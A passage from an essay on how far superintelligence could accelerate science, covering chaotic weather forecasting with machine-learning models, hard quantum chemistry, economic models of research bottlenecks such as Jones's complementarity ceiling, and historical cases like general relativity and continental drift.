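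It isn't certain that real air behaves like this. Palmer wrote that nobody knew whether the limit followed rigorously from the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and linked the question to a famous unsolved problem about them. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) has since resolved that problem with an AI-generated proof that a smoothly moving fluid can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. That proof doesn't establish a limit for weather, because it doesn't show that small errors spoil every forecast within a fixed time. According to *RG theory of spontaneous stochasticity for Sabra model of turbulence* (2025), the evidence for this kind of unpredictability is convincing in toy models, but the phenomenon is poorly understood in realistic three-dimensional fluids.

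Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 study that extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. They tested the limit using GraphCast, a machine-learning model that Google DeepMind trained on past weather. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the recorded starting conditions until GraphCast's forecast matched the real weather as closely as possible. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 cases where they matched the forecasts to 32 days of weather, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and detectably better than chance for 33.

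Vonich and Hakim needed to know the outcome to find these starting conditions, so their method can't be used to forecast. Their result is meant to show that such starting conditions exist, but that is open to doubt. Each starting state contains millions of adjustable numbers, although that is only 1.6% of the number of values in the weather data it had to match. The adjustments also seem to have partly corrected GraphCast's mistakes, because the same starting conditions reduced the four-day error by 62% in GraphCast but only 21% in another model, Pangu-Weather.

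Models like these may also lack the effect that Lorenz described. Palmer recounts a test in which Tobias Selz and George Craig made the initial errors a thousand times smaller. In physics-based models the differences between forecasts then grew very fast, as Lorenz's theory predicts, but in Pangu-Weather they didn't. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) found that four newer models, designed to produce a range of possible forecasts, also reproduce the rapid early growth poorly, though they tested only one starting date.

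Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that this is because the training data leaves out small, fast processes. Pangu-Weather comes in versions that step forward 24 hours or one hour at a time. The 24-hour version made skilful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The one-hour version showed something much like it, but its forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained models on complete data from a simplified system. These models behaved more like the real system but forecast its large-scale features about seven times worse.

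This makes GraphCast questionable evidence about how predictable the atmosphere is. Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere, not just another simulation, so small errors may affect large weather patterns less than Lorenz thought. They may be right, and the two-week limit seems less certain than is usually assumed. But even a limit of four or five weeks would rule out predicting the weather on a particular day next year.

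Hassanzadeh and colleagues also mention an old estimate that forecasting from past records alone would take 10^30 years of data, but today's models use about 40 years. The estimate assumed that forecasters would search the records for a day almost identical to today, and modern models learn differently. A limit of one method can look like a limit of the data itself, so a superintelligence might well overcome some limits that now seem fundamental.

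Scientists can at best give accurate probabilities for whatever remains unpredictable, which *Beyond chaos* (2025) calls the proper goal. Weather centres typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points and see how far they diverge. Aid agencies use the resulting probabilities to send supplies before a disaster happens.

### Equations that are too hard to solve

Scientists sometimes run experiments because they can't do the calculation. In the 19th century Henri Poincaré proved that no general formula describes the motion of three bodies attracting one another, but astronomers can still calculate the planets' paths step by step.

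Cleverness can greatly reduce the computing such calculations need. A direct simulation of the whole solar system has to advance in steps of about half a day, because Mercury moves so fast. Laskar instead derived equations for how the orbits slowly change shape. The equations had 153,824 terms, but he could take steps of 500 years, and he covered 200 million years in a few hours of computing. At the time, the only realistic direct simulation of all the planets covered 4,400 years. Later direct simulations covering 3 million years agreed with his results.

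The potential gain is larger in quantum chemistry, because in principle the Schrödinger equation gives the energy and behaviour of any molecule. But the size of an exact description of a molecule's electrons grows exponentially with the number of states they can occupy. For 100 states, each either filled or empty, the description can need up to 2^100 numbers, which no computer could store. According to *Computational Complexity in Electronic Structure* (2012), every known efficient method relies on approximations.

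Some of this difficulty seems permanent. In practice, chemists describe electrons using a fixed set of mathematical functions. *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (2021) proves that finding the lowest energy in this form of the problem is QMA-complete. Roughly, this means that a quantum computer could check a correct answer given the right evidence, but most computer scientists believe that even a quantum computer couldn't find the answer quickly in every case. If they're right, no amount of intelligence will produce a fast method that always works.

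The proof builds its hard cases from an unusual set of functions, and it is not known whether the problem is still hard for ordinary nuclei and well-chosen functions. *Quantum Chemistry in the Age of Quantum Computing* (2018) also argues for optimism, because real molecules are a much more restricted class than the systems in the general hardness results. Besides, chemists mostly care about molecules that settle into a stable state on their own. If a molecule does this quickly in a flask, a quantum computer could probably simulate the process.

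A superintelligence could therefore replace many chemical measurements by finding better approximations or designing better computers. Chemists would still have to test some predictions, because it's often hard to know how wrong an approximation is without checking it against a real substance.

### Other ways to manage with less new data

Researchers can also reduce the number of experiments they need by choosing more informative ones. Eberhardt and colleagues mention work from 2001 by Murphy, and independently by Tong and Koller, on how to pick the intervention expected to reveal the most about a causal system. The method is to list the possible explanations, give each a probability and calculate how much information each experiment would provide on average. A yes/no test provides one bit on average if both results are equally likely, but only about 0.08 bits if the result is 99% certain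 in advance, so one well-chosen test can provide as much information as a dozen poorly chosen ones.

The weakness of this method is that it relies on the researcher's own probabilities. If the true explanation isn't on the researcher's list of possibilities, the experiment that would reveal it may look like a waste of time. A superintelligence would presumably make better lists, and that might matter more than doing the calculation accurately.

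Running tests in parallel saves time but can take more tests. Suppose a toxicologist wants to find which of 1,000 increasing doses is the first to kill a cell culture, and each test takes two weeks. Repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range takes 10 tests but 20 weeks. Testing 999 of the doses at once takes two weeks. Testing 31 evenly spaced doses, and then 31 more within the interval that contains the first lethal dose, takes four weeks and 62 tests. Automated laboratories can make the extra tests cheaper. The binary-number design avoids this trade-off because the researcher can plan all 11 experiments in advance and run them together.

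Simulations let researchers try thousands of designs and build only the best few. This works well for planetary motion, where the equations are known and almost complete. The method is riskier when the simulation is partly wrong, because a powerful search can exploit the simulation's errors. Something like this may have happened with GraphCast's adjusted starting conditions, which lost much of their advantage when used in another model. A superintelligence would search harder than people do, so it might need more real-world checks on its simulations, at least at first.

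Better instruments help much more in some situations than in others. A more accurate test greatly helped the earlier search through a billion hypotheses, but in a chaotic system a similar improvement might extend predictions by only a few days. A better camera would not help with Emadi's panel of lamps, because the researcher needs a way to force the relays off.

Finally, researchers can combine findings that others have published separately. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson proposed, without running any experiments, that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten too much in the cold. There were about 2,000 articles on Raynaud's and 1,000 on fish oil, but the two groups of researchers seemed unaware of each other. Swanson connected articles describing thick blood, sticky platelets and overreactive blood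 vessels in Raynaud's with articles describing how fish oil changed all three.

Doctors at Albany Medical College later gave fish oil to 32 Raynaud's patients in a controlled trial. Swanson reported in a 1989 letter that they concluded fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure". The trial was small and its conclusion cautious, but it supported a hypothesis that came entirely from reading. In *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications* (2013), Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues recovered the same link semi-automatically, using software that extracts claims from medical articles.

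Cameron and colleagues knew what they were looking for, which makes the task much easier. Ten thousand medical topics form about 50 million pairs, and a great many of those must share some intermediate term by coincidence. A superintelligence that had read everything could probably judge which links were plausible much better than 2013 software could, and it might find many that people have missed. Testing whether fish oil works would still require giving it to patients.

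## Economic models of the return to intelligence in each field

A mind that read a million times faster than Swanson would have reached the fish oil hypothesis sooner, but the trial to test it would have taken just as long. Economists have a standard way to calculate how much a project gains when only some of its parts improve, and several have now applied it to AI and research. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) gives the most useful version. In it, Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, aims to put numbers on what Amodei called the marginal returns to intelligence.

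### Research as a list of tasks

In the model, a research project is a long list of tasks, such as choosing a question, growing cells and analysing the results. People can do all of these tasks, and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do some of them. The project's speed depends on what share of the tasks machines do, how good they are at those tasks, and the complementarity parameter θ, which determines how much the weakest tasks hold back the rest.

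θ works by setting the type of average that combines the tasks. For two tasks with outputs a and b, the project's rate of progress is proportional to

((a^θ + b^θ)/2)^(1/θ).

Suppose both outputs start at 1, and then AI improves one of them enormously:

| θ | Type of average | One output rises to 100 | One output rises to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 50.5 | about 500,000 |
| 0 (as a limit) | Geometric | 10 | 1,000 |
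| −1 | Harmonic | 1.98 | just under 2 |
| −∞ (as a limit) | Smallest value | 1 | 1 |

The average speed on a journey is a harmonic average of the speeds on each part. Someone who could teleport through the first half of a trip would still have to walk the second half, so their average speed could at most double. Jones assumes that θ is below zero in research, so his model always has a ceiling of this kind, but how high it is remains an open question.

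### Deriving the ceiling

The project divides a fixed budget among its tasks to make progress as fast as possible. If one unit of a task's output costs c, the task's best share of the budget is proportional to c^b, where b = θ/(θ − 1), which lies between 0 and 1 when θ is negative. The rate of progress is then proportional to the budget divided by S^(1/b), where S is the sum of c^b over all the tasks.

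If AI becomes infinitely good at a task, its cost falls to zero and it drops out of the sum. Let u be the untouched share, meaning the fraction of spending that goes on tasks AI doesn't improve. When AI becomes infinitely good at everything else, the sum shrinks to u times its old value, so progress speeds up by a factor of

u^(−1/b) = u^((1−θ)/θ),

which is 1/u² when θ is −1.

At θ = −1, tasks that take a share u of the budget also cause a share u of the delay, so eliminating all the other delays makes the project 1/u times as fast. This also frees the money spent on the other tasks, and spending it all on the remaining tasks makes them 1/u times as fast, for a total speedup of 1/u².

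The next table applies the formula to three invented fields with made-up untouched shares. The first is meant to resemble pure mathematics, and the third a laboratory science with expensive experiments.

| Illustrative field | Untouched share | Speed-up if AI makes the other tasks 10 times more productive | 100 times | Infinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly thinking | 0.05 | 8.1 | 48 | 400 |
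| Mixed | 0.3 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 11 |
| Mostly experiments | 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

In the field that is mostly experiments, a hundredfold improvement gets most of the available gain, so a superintelligence would add very little beyond what a very good AI could do. In the field that is mostly thinking, the same improvement gets only about an eighth of the available gain. The difference between a very good AI and a superintelligence therefore matters mainly in fields where experiments are a small part of the cost.

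In the model, the marginal return to intelligence equals the share of spending that goes to tasks AI does. If that share is a third, a 1% better AI speeds up the field by about a third of 1%. The return shrinks as AI improves, because those tasks get cheaper and take up a smaller share of the budget.

### Jones's own figures

Jones starts from US and OECD statistics in which wages make up about two thirds of research spending, and machines, materials and buildings make up the other third. If everything in that third became infinitely productive but people kept all their current tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of the non-labour tasks, because the rest needed things like particle accelerators and laboratory buildings, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

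A 44% increase in productivity growth would matter a great deal over time, even if it may seem small for infinite intelligence. Over 150 years, growth of 1.8% a year multiplies living standards by about 15, while growth of 2.6%, which is roughly 44% faster, multiplies them by about 50.

Much larger gains require AI to take over tasks that people do now. With infinitely capable machines, automating 25% of human tasks would make progress 4 times as fast, and automating 90% would make it 225 times as fast. Jones also finds that, at θ = −1, no level of machine ability can make progress ten times as fast until AI takes over about half of human research tasks. If it takes over 60%, machines need to be about 100 times as productive as they are now, and if it takes over 80%, only about 10 times. AI that can do more kinds of work therefore helps more than AI that does the same work even better.

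The 225 figure assumes that all the machine tasks, including those done by telescopes and centrifuges, have become infinitely productive too. If half of the non-labour spending instead stays as it is, as in the example that gave 1.44, automating 90% of human tasks would make progress only about 18 times as fast, and automating all of them about 36 times as fast. In a field with a lot of equipment, the equipment becomes the main limit once human labour no longer slows progress.

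Amodei's forecast for biology amounts to roughly a tenfold acceleration. At θ = −1, this would need an untouched share below about 32%, unless AI also made experiments cheaper. Whether that's plausible depends on how much of biology's budget pays for things that smarter software can't replace. Accounting categories like "non-labour spending" don't measure this. Technicians' wages, for example, count as labour even if most of the job is handling mice.

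All these multiples apply to the moment when AI improves. If discoveries get harder to make as a field advances, the initial burst of progress fades. Jones thinks this is likely for both economic growth and the number of transistors on a chip, since researchers have needed more and more effort to sustain the same percentage growth in each. Progress toward a broad goal also depends on several fields. Someone cured of heart disease can still get dementia, so a large increase in lifespan would need breakthroughs against many diseases.

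### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The value θ = −1 comes from a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated how a team's results depend on its members in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. θ was below zero in every field, meaning that a team's weaker members affected its results more than its stronger ones did. The median estimate was about −1.

This is real evidence, but it measures something rather different from what the model requires. Ahmadpoor and Jones varied the people in teams, not the machines. A weak co-author might spoil a paper by making mistakes that the others miss, but we can learn little from that about how far brilliant data analysis can make up for a shortage of data. Jones is right that the same analytic principles apply to both, but θ could still differ. Calculating the ceiling also requires extrapolating from the ordinary range of human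 ability to infinity, and nobody has checked that θ stays the same over that range.

Jones has other arguments for a low θ. A single error at a critical step can ruin a rocket or a drug, however good the rest of the work is. Computers have also already brought near-infinite improvement at particular tasks. Jones's computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix for a statistical analysis, which would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't advanced millions of times faster.

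The matrix example is good evidence that θ isn't positive, but much weaker evidence that θ is −1 rather than, say, −0.5. At either value, the model predicts a modest gain from perfecting a task with a small share of the budget, and economists spent very little on inverting huge matrices by hand because they knew it was hopeless.

θ matters much less in some fields than in others. At θ = −0.5 the ceilings for the three invented fields rise to 8,000, 37 and 4.6. At θ = −2 they fall to 89, 6.1 and 2.2. The field that is mostly experiments gets only a few times faster in every case, so measuring its untouched share precisely would be more useful than arguing about θ. For the field that is mostly thinking, the ceiling is so uncertain that the formula shows little more than that it is high.

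### Computing power and labour in AI research

Nearly all AI research happens on computers, but it takes a great deal of computing power as well as thinking, because researchers test their ideas by training models. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power in this work, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

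Whitfill and Wu use the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − θ). Jones's θ of −1 corresponds to a σ of 0.5. A σ above 1 means θ is positive, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of computing power. They estimated σ from how the labs responded to prices. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing and a lab then uses 2% more computing per employee, σ is 2.

Computing became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and labs bought so much more of it that the estimated σ was 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation on the assumption that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models, rather than computing power as such. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The new estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from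 zero. If σ were zero, extra thinking would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The first estimate corresponds to a θ of about 0.6, which implies no ceiling, and the second to a θ of minus infinity, which implies a stricter ceiling than Jones's. Neither is very reliable. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because of it.

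The first estimate is also sensitive to how the price of computing is calculated. In one robustness check, a different calculation lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89. The paper describes the result as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 implies a ceiling, which the original estimate did not.

The two estimates conflict mainly because it is unclear whether small experiments can stand in for large ones, and better data might not settle this. If a researcher could predict how an idea would work at full scale from a test a thousandth of the size, the same computers could run a thousand times as many useful tests. People can already do this to some extent. An AI that did it much better would be replacing experiments with intelligence, and data from human researchers wouldn't show how far that could go. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists other inputs that could also run short: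 the computing power needed to train AI systems and to run them as researchers, data, and human labour.

### Multiplying four stages

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, use a different kind of model, in which scientific productivity is the product of four numbers: the chance that a team comes up with a research question in a given period, the chance that it finds an idea that might answer the question, the chance that a particular design works when tested, and the number of tests a scientist can run in a given time.

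The main example is drug discovery. The question might be how to block a malfunctioning protein. The idea is a class of small molecules that could bind to it, the design is one specific molecule, and the test is a physical check of whether that molecule binds.

Agrawal and colleagues write a lot about bottlenecks, but bottlenecks are less severe in their formula than in Jones's. Because the four numbers are multiplied, doubling any of them doubles the result, however low the others are. The first three are probabilities and can't exceed 1, which limits the gain from improving each one. A team that finds a good question half the time can at most double its productivity by getting better at finding questions. If only one candidate molecule in 1,000 works, an AI that always picked the right one would make the team 1,000 times as productive. The potential gain is therefore largest where researchers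 currently have to guess most.

Jones disagrees with Agrawal and colleagues about whether better designs can replace tests. In Jones's model, tests are a task that someone has to pay for, and better designs can't eliminate them. Agrawal and colleagues' formula lets a better design replace 999 failed tests, which is close to the argument in the reply to Kelly's "Thinkism". Their formula seems closer to the truth for screening molecules. Better design would help less with clinical trials. If nine in ten drugs fail in trials, perfect design would eliminate nine of every ten trials, but the remaining one would take just as long.

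The two models also give almost opposite rankings of the fields. Jones expects superintelligence to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, but drug development and particle physics perhaps only modestly. Agrawal and colleagues see more promise in medicine and other data-rich parts of biology than in theoretical physics, where new ideas may have no data to build on. Most of the difference comes from the kind of AI they assume. Agrawal and colleagues assume systems that find patterns in large datasets while people supply the judgement, whereas Jones lets AI become infinitely good at the tasks it can do. Jones's ranking therefore seems more reliable for a superintelligence.

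Agrawal and colleagues use "judgement" to mean the ability to see what matters about a situation, including its causes and its ethical side. One of their examples is a study in which Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan trained an algorithm to predict from mug shots whether judges would detain defendants before trial. The algorithm then altered the photographs to make release more likely, and people compared them with the originals and named the differences. The defendants most likely to be released looked well-groomed and full-faced. Researchers would probably have missed the second feature without the algorithm, but they still needed people to put it into words.

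They assume that people will keep an advantage in judgement for about ten years. Part of their evidence is ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that test whether someone can work out a rule from a few examples. In January 2026 the best AI systems scored 54%, against 60% for an individual person. But AI had scored in the low single digits when the test came out in 2025, so the gap looks more likely to close than to last. A superintelligence would by definition have better judgement than people about nearly everything factual. People might keep an advantage only in deciding what they want, such as how much risk of side effects they would accept from a more effective drug.

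### The saturation argument

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. It divides production into a physical part, which changes the world, and an intelligence part, which makes those changes useful. In a restaurant, for example, the cook's work is the physical part and the recipe is the intelligence part. A better recipe improves the meal up to a point, but it won't let the same kitchen feed twice as many people.

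Their formula is Jones's generalised average with only two inputs. If the two are complements and the physical input stays fixed, output approaches a finite limit as intelligence grows. The limit is lower than Jones's for the same θ, because nobody can move money from thinking to physical work. At θ = −1 it is 1/u instead of 1/u², where u is now the weight on the physical part, so the three invented fields would speed up by at most 20, 3.3 and 1.7 times. Another economist, Chad Jones, gets a comparable result for the whole economy. According to Agrawal and colleagues, he calculates that perfectly automating all cognitive labour, which makes up about a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50%.

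Kording and Marinescu's evidence is mostly about past increases in various kinds of intelligence. Computers and telecommunications added at most one percentage point a year to economic growth at their peak, although computing power was growing exponentially. In a 2024 survey of American adults, people who used generative AI said it saved them 5.4% of their working time, which came to 1.4% across all workers.

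These figures are consistent with saturation but are only weak evidence for it. The chatbots of 2024 weren't very capable, and many people had barely started to use them, so we would expect a small effect even if the economy could absorb far more intelligence. Kording and Marinescu also use a value from a study of capital and labour in manufacturing to represent how well intelligence can replace physical inputs. Research could easily be different, because its product is knowledge, and a scientist who already knows enough to rule out an experiment doesn't have to run it.

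Kording and Marinescu say the argument would fail if technology keeps turning physical tasks into virtual ones, or if robots become good and cheap enough. Intelligence could then keep adding to output without limit. They doubt this will happen soon. The price of getting AI to do a given task has been halving about every six months, while by their figures the price of the average industrial robot took 30 years to fall from more than $100,000 to about $20,000.

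### When budgets, prices and tasks change

Jones's model holds the research budget, prices and the list of tasks fixed. The budget is the easiest of these assumptions to relax. In the model, progress is proportional to spending, so if governments and companies responded to faster progress by doubling a field's budget, the ceiling on its progress would double.

The assumption about prices is more of a problem. Jones takes them as given because research is only about 3% of the economy, which is reasonable if AI transforms one laboratory or one field. But if thinking became nearly free everywhere, every laboratory would try to spend the savings on the same things: bench space, technicians, research animals and patients for trials. Prices would rise for those that take years to expand. In the worst case, the freed money would buy nothing extra, and the ceiling would drop from Jones's 1/u² to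 the 1/u of the saturation model. Spending more wouldn't shorten some delays at all, such as waiting for mice to age.

The assumption about tasks could be wrong in either direction. New tools sometimes create work for people. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cavalli, who found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold appeared because they needed people to check and interpret its predictions. In her comments on Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall similarly says that people still do a large share of the important tasks in particle physics, even though computers took over enormous calculations.

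On the other hand, a new technology is often most useful after people reorganize their work around it. Factory owners had to redesign their floors to take full advantage of electric power, so a list of the tasks electricity could do in a steam-powered factory would have missed much of the benefit. AI might change research in the same way. For example, automated laboratories could run experiments around the clock and immediately use each result to choose the next experiment.

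*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for part of this. In its model of AI research, better technology makes AI cheaper to use and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The second effect can be large. In the mixed field from the earlier table, an AI 100 times as good speeds up progress 7.3 times. Making the AI infinitely good raises that figure to 11, while keeping it 100 times as good and halving the untouched share, from 0.3 to 0.15, raises it to 18.

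AI could also help by making the untouched tasks cheaper. In Jones's model, if the cost of every untouched task falls by some factor, the ceiling rises by the same factor, whatever the value of θ. If a superintelligence designed instruments that made experiments ten times cheaper, the ceiling for the field that is mostly experiments would rise from 2.8 to 28. Most of the benefit of intelligence in such a field would then come from better instruments and methods, which is close to what Amodei expects in biology.

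How quickly this could happen would depend on the instrument, because developing one is itself a research project with an untouched share. Software that gets more information out of each microscope image could reach every laboratory within weeks. A new kind of particle accelerator would need land, magnets and years of construction, however quickly a superintelligence finished the design.

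## What limited past discoveries: instruments, observations or ideas

Jones's model requires an estimate of how much of a field's work better thinking can't replace. Research budgets don't record this, but history gives some indirect evidence. A discovery needs both an observation and a correct idea of what it means, and when the two came decades apart, we can see which one delayed the discovery.

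| Discovery | What came first | What it waited for | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational waves, ripples in space and time | Prediction, 1916 | Detection, 2015 | 99 years |
| The Higgs boson, a particle that helps explain why others have mass | Prediction, 1964 | Detection, 2012 | 48 years |
| A slow drift in Mercury's orbit | Observation, 1859 | Explanation, 1915 | 56 years |
| Superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials | Observation, 1911 | Explanation, 1957 | 46 years |

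Theory came before data in the first two cases and after it in the last two. In *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, the philosopher Samuel Schindler examined which order is more common among the physics Nobel Prizes from 1972 to 2024. He found 33 awards for discovering a new kind of thing or a new property of one. In 19, scientists observed something first and then worked out what it was, which took a median of one year. In the other 14, theorists predicted the discovery first, and the observation came a median of 38 years later.

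By these figures, ideas have come faster than observations in modern physics, which fits what Kelly and Amodei both say about particle accelerators. But the averages, 13 and 27 years, are closer together than the medians, because a few observations went unexplained for a very long time. Schindler also suspects that the Nobel committee favours especially difficult experiments.

The list leaves out nearly every observation that physicists still can't explain, because the committee rarely rewards one. Schindler found a single exception, the 1987 prize for materials that superconduct at unusually high temperatures. The list also leaves out unconfirmed predictions. Some observations were explained quickly only because someone had already worked on the theory. In 1967, James Bjorken predicted the pattern that gave physicists their first good evidence for quarks, the particles inside protons. Experimenters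 found the pattern unexpectedly in 1968 and then asked him to help interpret it. Schindler counts this as an observation that came first, because Bjorken's prediction hadn't guided the experiment.

### Would better minds have waited as long?

All these delays happened to human scientists, so we can't infer from them how long a better mind would have taken. Gravitational waves look like the clearest case of a theory that couldn't be tested until instruments improved. Krauss (2026) reports in *Discovery tools* that LIGO, the observatory that detected them, measured a change in distance of a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton. Nobody could have done that with the equipment available in 1916, when Einstein predicted the waves.

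LIGO detects gravitational waves with lasers. Einstein published the theory behind lasers in 1917, but Charles Townes didn't build the maser, their microwave forerunner, until 1954, at a cost of about $500. He used techniques from wartime radar, so thinking alone wouldn't have eliminated the 37-year delay, but it might well have shortened it. Theorists also lost time over gravitational waves. In 1936 Einstein briefly concluded that they didn't exist, and physicists were still arguing in the 1950s about whether they carried energy.

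Physicists took 46 years to explain superconductivity after its discovery in 1911, partly because they at first lacked the theory and evidence they needed. The explanation required quantum mechanics, which was only worked out in the 1920s, and drew on a 1950 finding that the temperature at which a metal starts to superconduct depends on the mass of its atoms. A superintelligence in 1911 might have guessed some of this, but it would have had much less to go on than the physicists who succeeded.

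### How Einstein reached general relativity

General relativity is the best example of a major theory that needed very little new data. Newton's theory of gravity was very accurate, and its one known failure was in predicting the orbit of Mercury, which rotates about 43 arcseconds per century more than the theory predicts. Astronomers blamed an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. This was a sensible guess, because unexplained deviations in the orbit of Uranus had led them to Neptune in 1846.

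A conflict between theories bothered Einstein. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind recounts how Einstein set out to replace Newton's gravitational force, which acts at a distance, with a field like those in Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism. Einstein's own 1905 theory of special relativity applied only to observers moving at constant velocity, and he also wanted a theory that covered acceleration.

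In 1907, while writing a review of relativity, Einstein had the idea that acceleration mimics gravity. By 1912 he had concluded from this that gravity bends light and slows clocks. He turned to his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, for a way to describe curved space and time. They drew on geometry that others had already developed and set out requirements for the theory. For example, falling objects had to follow the straightest possible paths through curved spacetime, and gravity's own energy had to produce more gravity. In weak fields, the equations had to give the same answers as Newton's.

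Grossmann found the right measure of curvature and derived equations very close to the final ones of general relativity. He and Einstein then rejected them, because a wrong assumption about what an unchanging gravitational field looks like led them to conclude that the equations did not agree with Newton's theory for weak gravity. In 1913 they published ten complicated equations instead, and Einstein spent two years trying to justify them.

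By the summer of 1915 he knew that these equations got Mercury's orbit wrong and couldn't deal with rotation. That November, with the mathematician David Hilbert working on the same problem, he submitted a paper a week for four weeks. The third correctly predicted Mercury's orbit. The fourth contained the finished equations:

R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κ T_ik

The left side describes the curvature of spacetime and the right side the matter and energy that cause it.

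General relativity depended very little on new measurements. Einstein relied on the fact that all objects fall at the same rate, which Newton had checked to one part in a thousand and the physicist Loránd Eötvös later checked to about one part in a billion. He also used the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, a single number that astronomers knew to about two digits, so it contained less than seven bits of information. It still helped him reject the wrong equations and trust the right ones. The other famous evidence, such as the measured bending of starlight, came after the theory.

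Einstein used a great deal of old data, however, condensed into Newton's and Maxwell's laws. His work is therefore a precedent for finding a new theory by looking for contradictions between good existing ones, not for inferring relativity from a falling apple. A superintelligence could use the same method in any field that has good theories, and it would be much less likely to lose two years to a mistake like Grossmann's.

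A far better mind might have found general relativity a few decades before Einstein, though this is a guess. Maxwell had published his equations by 1865, and Riemann's work on curved spaces was in print by 1868. Zahavy doubts that a system that only tries to fit the data better would have found the theory at all. The errors in Newton's predictions were so small that inventing the planet Vulcan would have looked like a simpler fix than rebuilding space and time.

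### DNA and continental drift

Rosalind Franklin's laboratory took its best-known X-ray photograph of DNA in May 1952, and James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the double helix structure within a year. Linus Pauling, one of the best chemists of the century, worked from older, blurrier photographs and published an incorrect structure with three strands. His failure suggests that the photographs mattered more than brilliance, although he also made a basic chemical error that a more careful thinker would have caught.

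Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift, the idea that the continents had once been joined and had since moved apart, in 1912. He pointed to matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic, but most geologists rejected the idea for about 50 years. They changed their minds in the 1960s, after ships had crossed the oceans towing magnetometers, which navies had used to find submarines. The readings showed matching magnetic stripes on either side of underwater ridges, which suggested that new sea floor was forming there and spreading outwards.

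A better judge of evidence might have given Wegener's theory of continental drift much higher odds from the start. The main objection was that nothing seemed strong enough to move a continent, and by about 1930 the geologist Arthur Holmes had suggested a plausible mechanism, slow currents of hot rock beneath the continents. Magnetometer data from the sea floor later settled the question for people who had undervalued the evidence they already had. A superintelligence might have been fairly confident 30 years earlier, though without the sea-floor data it would have known far less about how the continents move.

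### Do new tools drive discovery?

Single cases can support almost any view, so Alexander Krauss, who studies how science works, collected 761 major discoveries. They include all 533 that won a Nobel Prize between 1901 and 2022, and 228 others from lists of great scientists. Krauss reports in *Redefining the scientific method* (2024) that 94% involved observation, 81% involved hypothesis testing and 75% involved an experiment. The 6% that didn't involve observation include Roger Penrose's mathematical proof about black holes.

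Krauss's main finding is that all the discoveries used a sophisticated method or instrument. This is weak evidence that tools are the bottleneck, because his definition is so broad that almost any discovery would meet it. It includes mathematics and statistics, so even Penrose's proof counts. Discoveries can also all require something without being limited by it.

AcademicJobs reports that Krauss found that discoveries in the 1800s came an average of 30 years after the tool that made them possible, while 51% of those since 1975 came within four years. If so, scientists now use new tools quickly, and once a tool exists, a superintelligence could speed up many discoveries by only a few years. It could save more time by inventing the tool sooner. In *Predictable serendipity*, Krauss adds that even lucky finds tend to follow the first use of a new tool, as when a discharge tube revealed X-rays.

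Scientific tools can be cheap to invent. Krauss looked at ten that each led to at least four later Nobel-winning discoveries, including the electron microscope, the centrifuge and PCR, a way of copying DNA. He estimates that six cost under $1,000 to develop in today's money and the other four under $10,000. Ernest Lawrence built his first particle accelerator for about $25, or $467 today. These figures presumably leave out salaries and equipment the laboratories already had, and later accelerators cost billions. Even so, money can't have been the main obstacle to the first versions.

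Techniques that could have been developed years earlier are some of the best historical support for Amodei's claim that more talented researchers could produce new techniques much faster. PCR is a good example. Another laboratory described something very similar in 1971, but Kary Mullis didn't develop PCR until the 1980s, when he used little more than a test tube, some simple reagents and a source of heat.

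Krauss concludes instead that great tools generally come from practical people fixing the faults of earlier tools, not from abstract theory. This is true of several of his ten tools, but at least three don't fit well. The maser relied on Einstein's work from 1917. Modern statistics is itself a body of theory. Max von Laue, who gets the credit for X-ray diffraction, was a theoretical physicist. He reasoned that the regular rows of atoms in a crystal should scatter X-rays into a pattern, and two colleagues then tested the idea.

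### Dyson on ideas and tools

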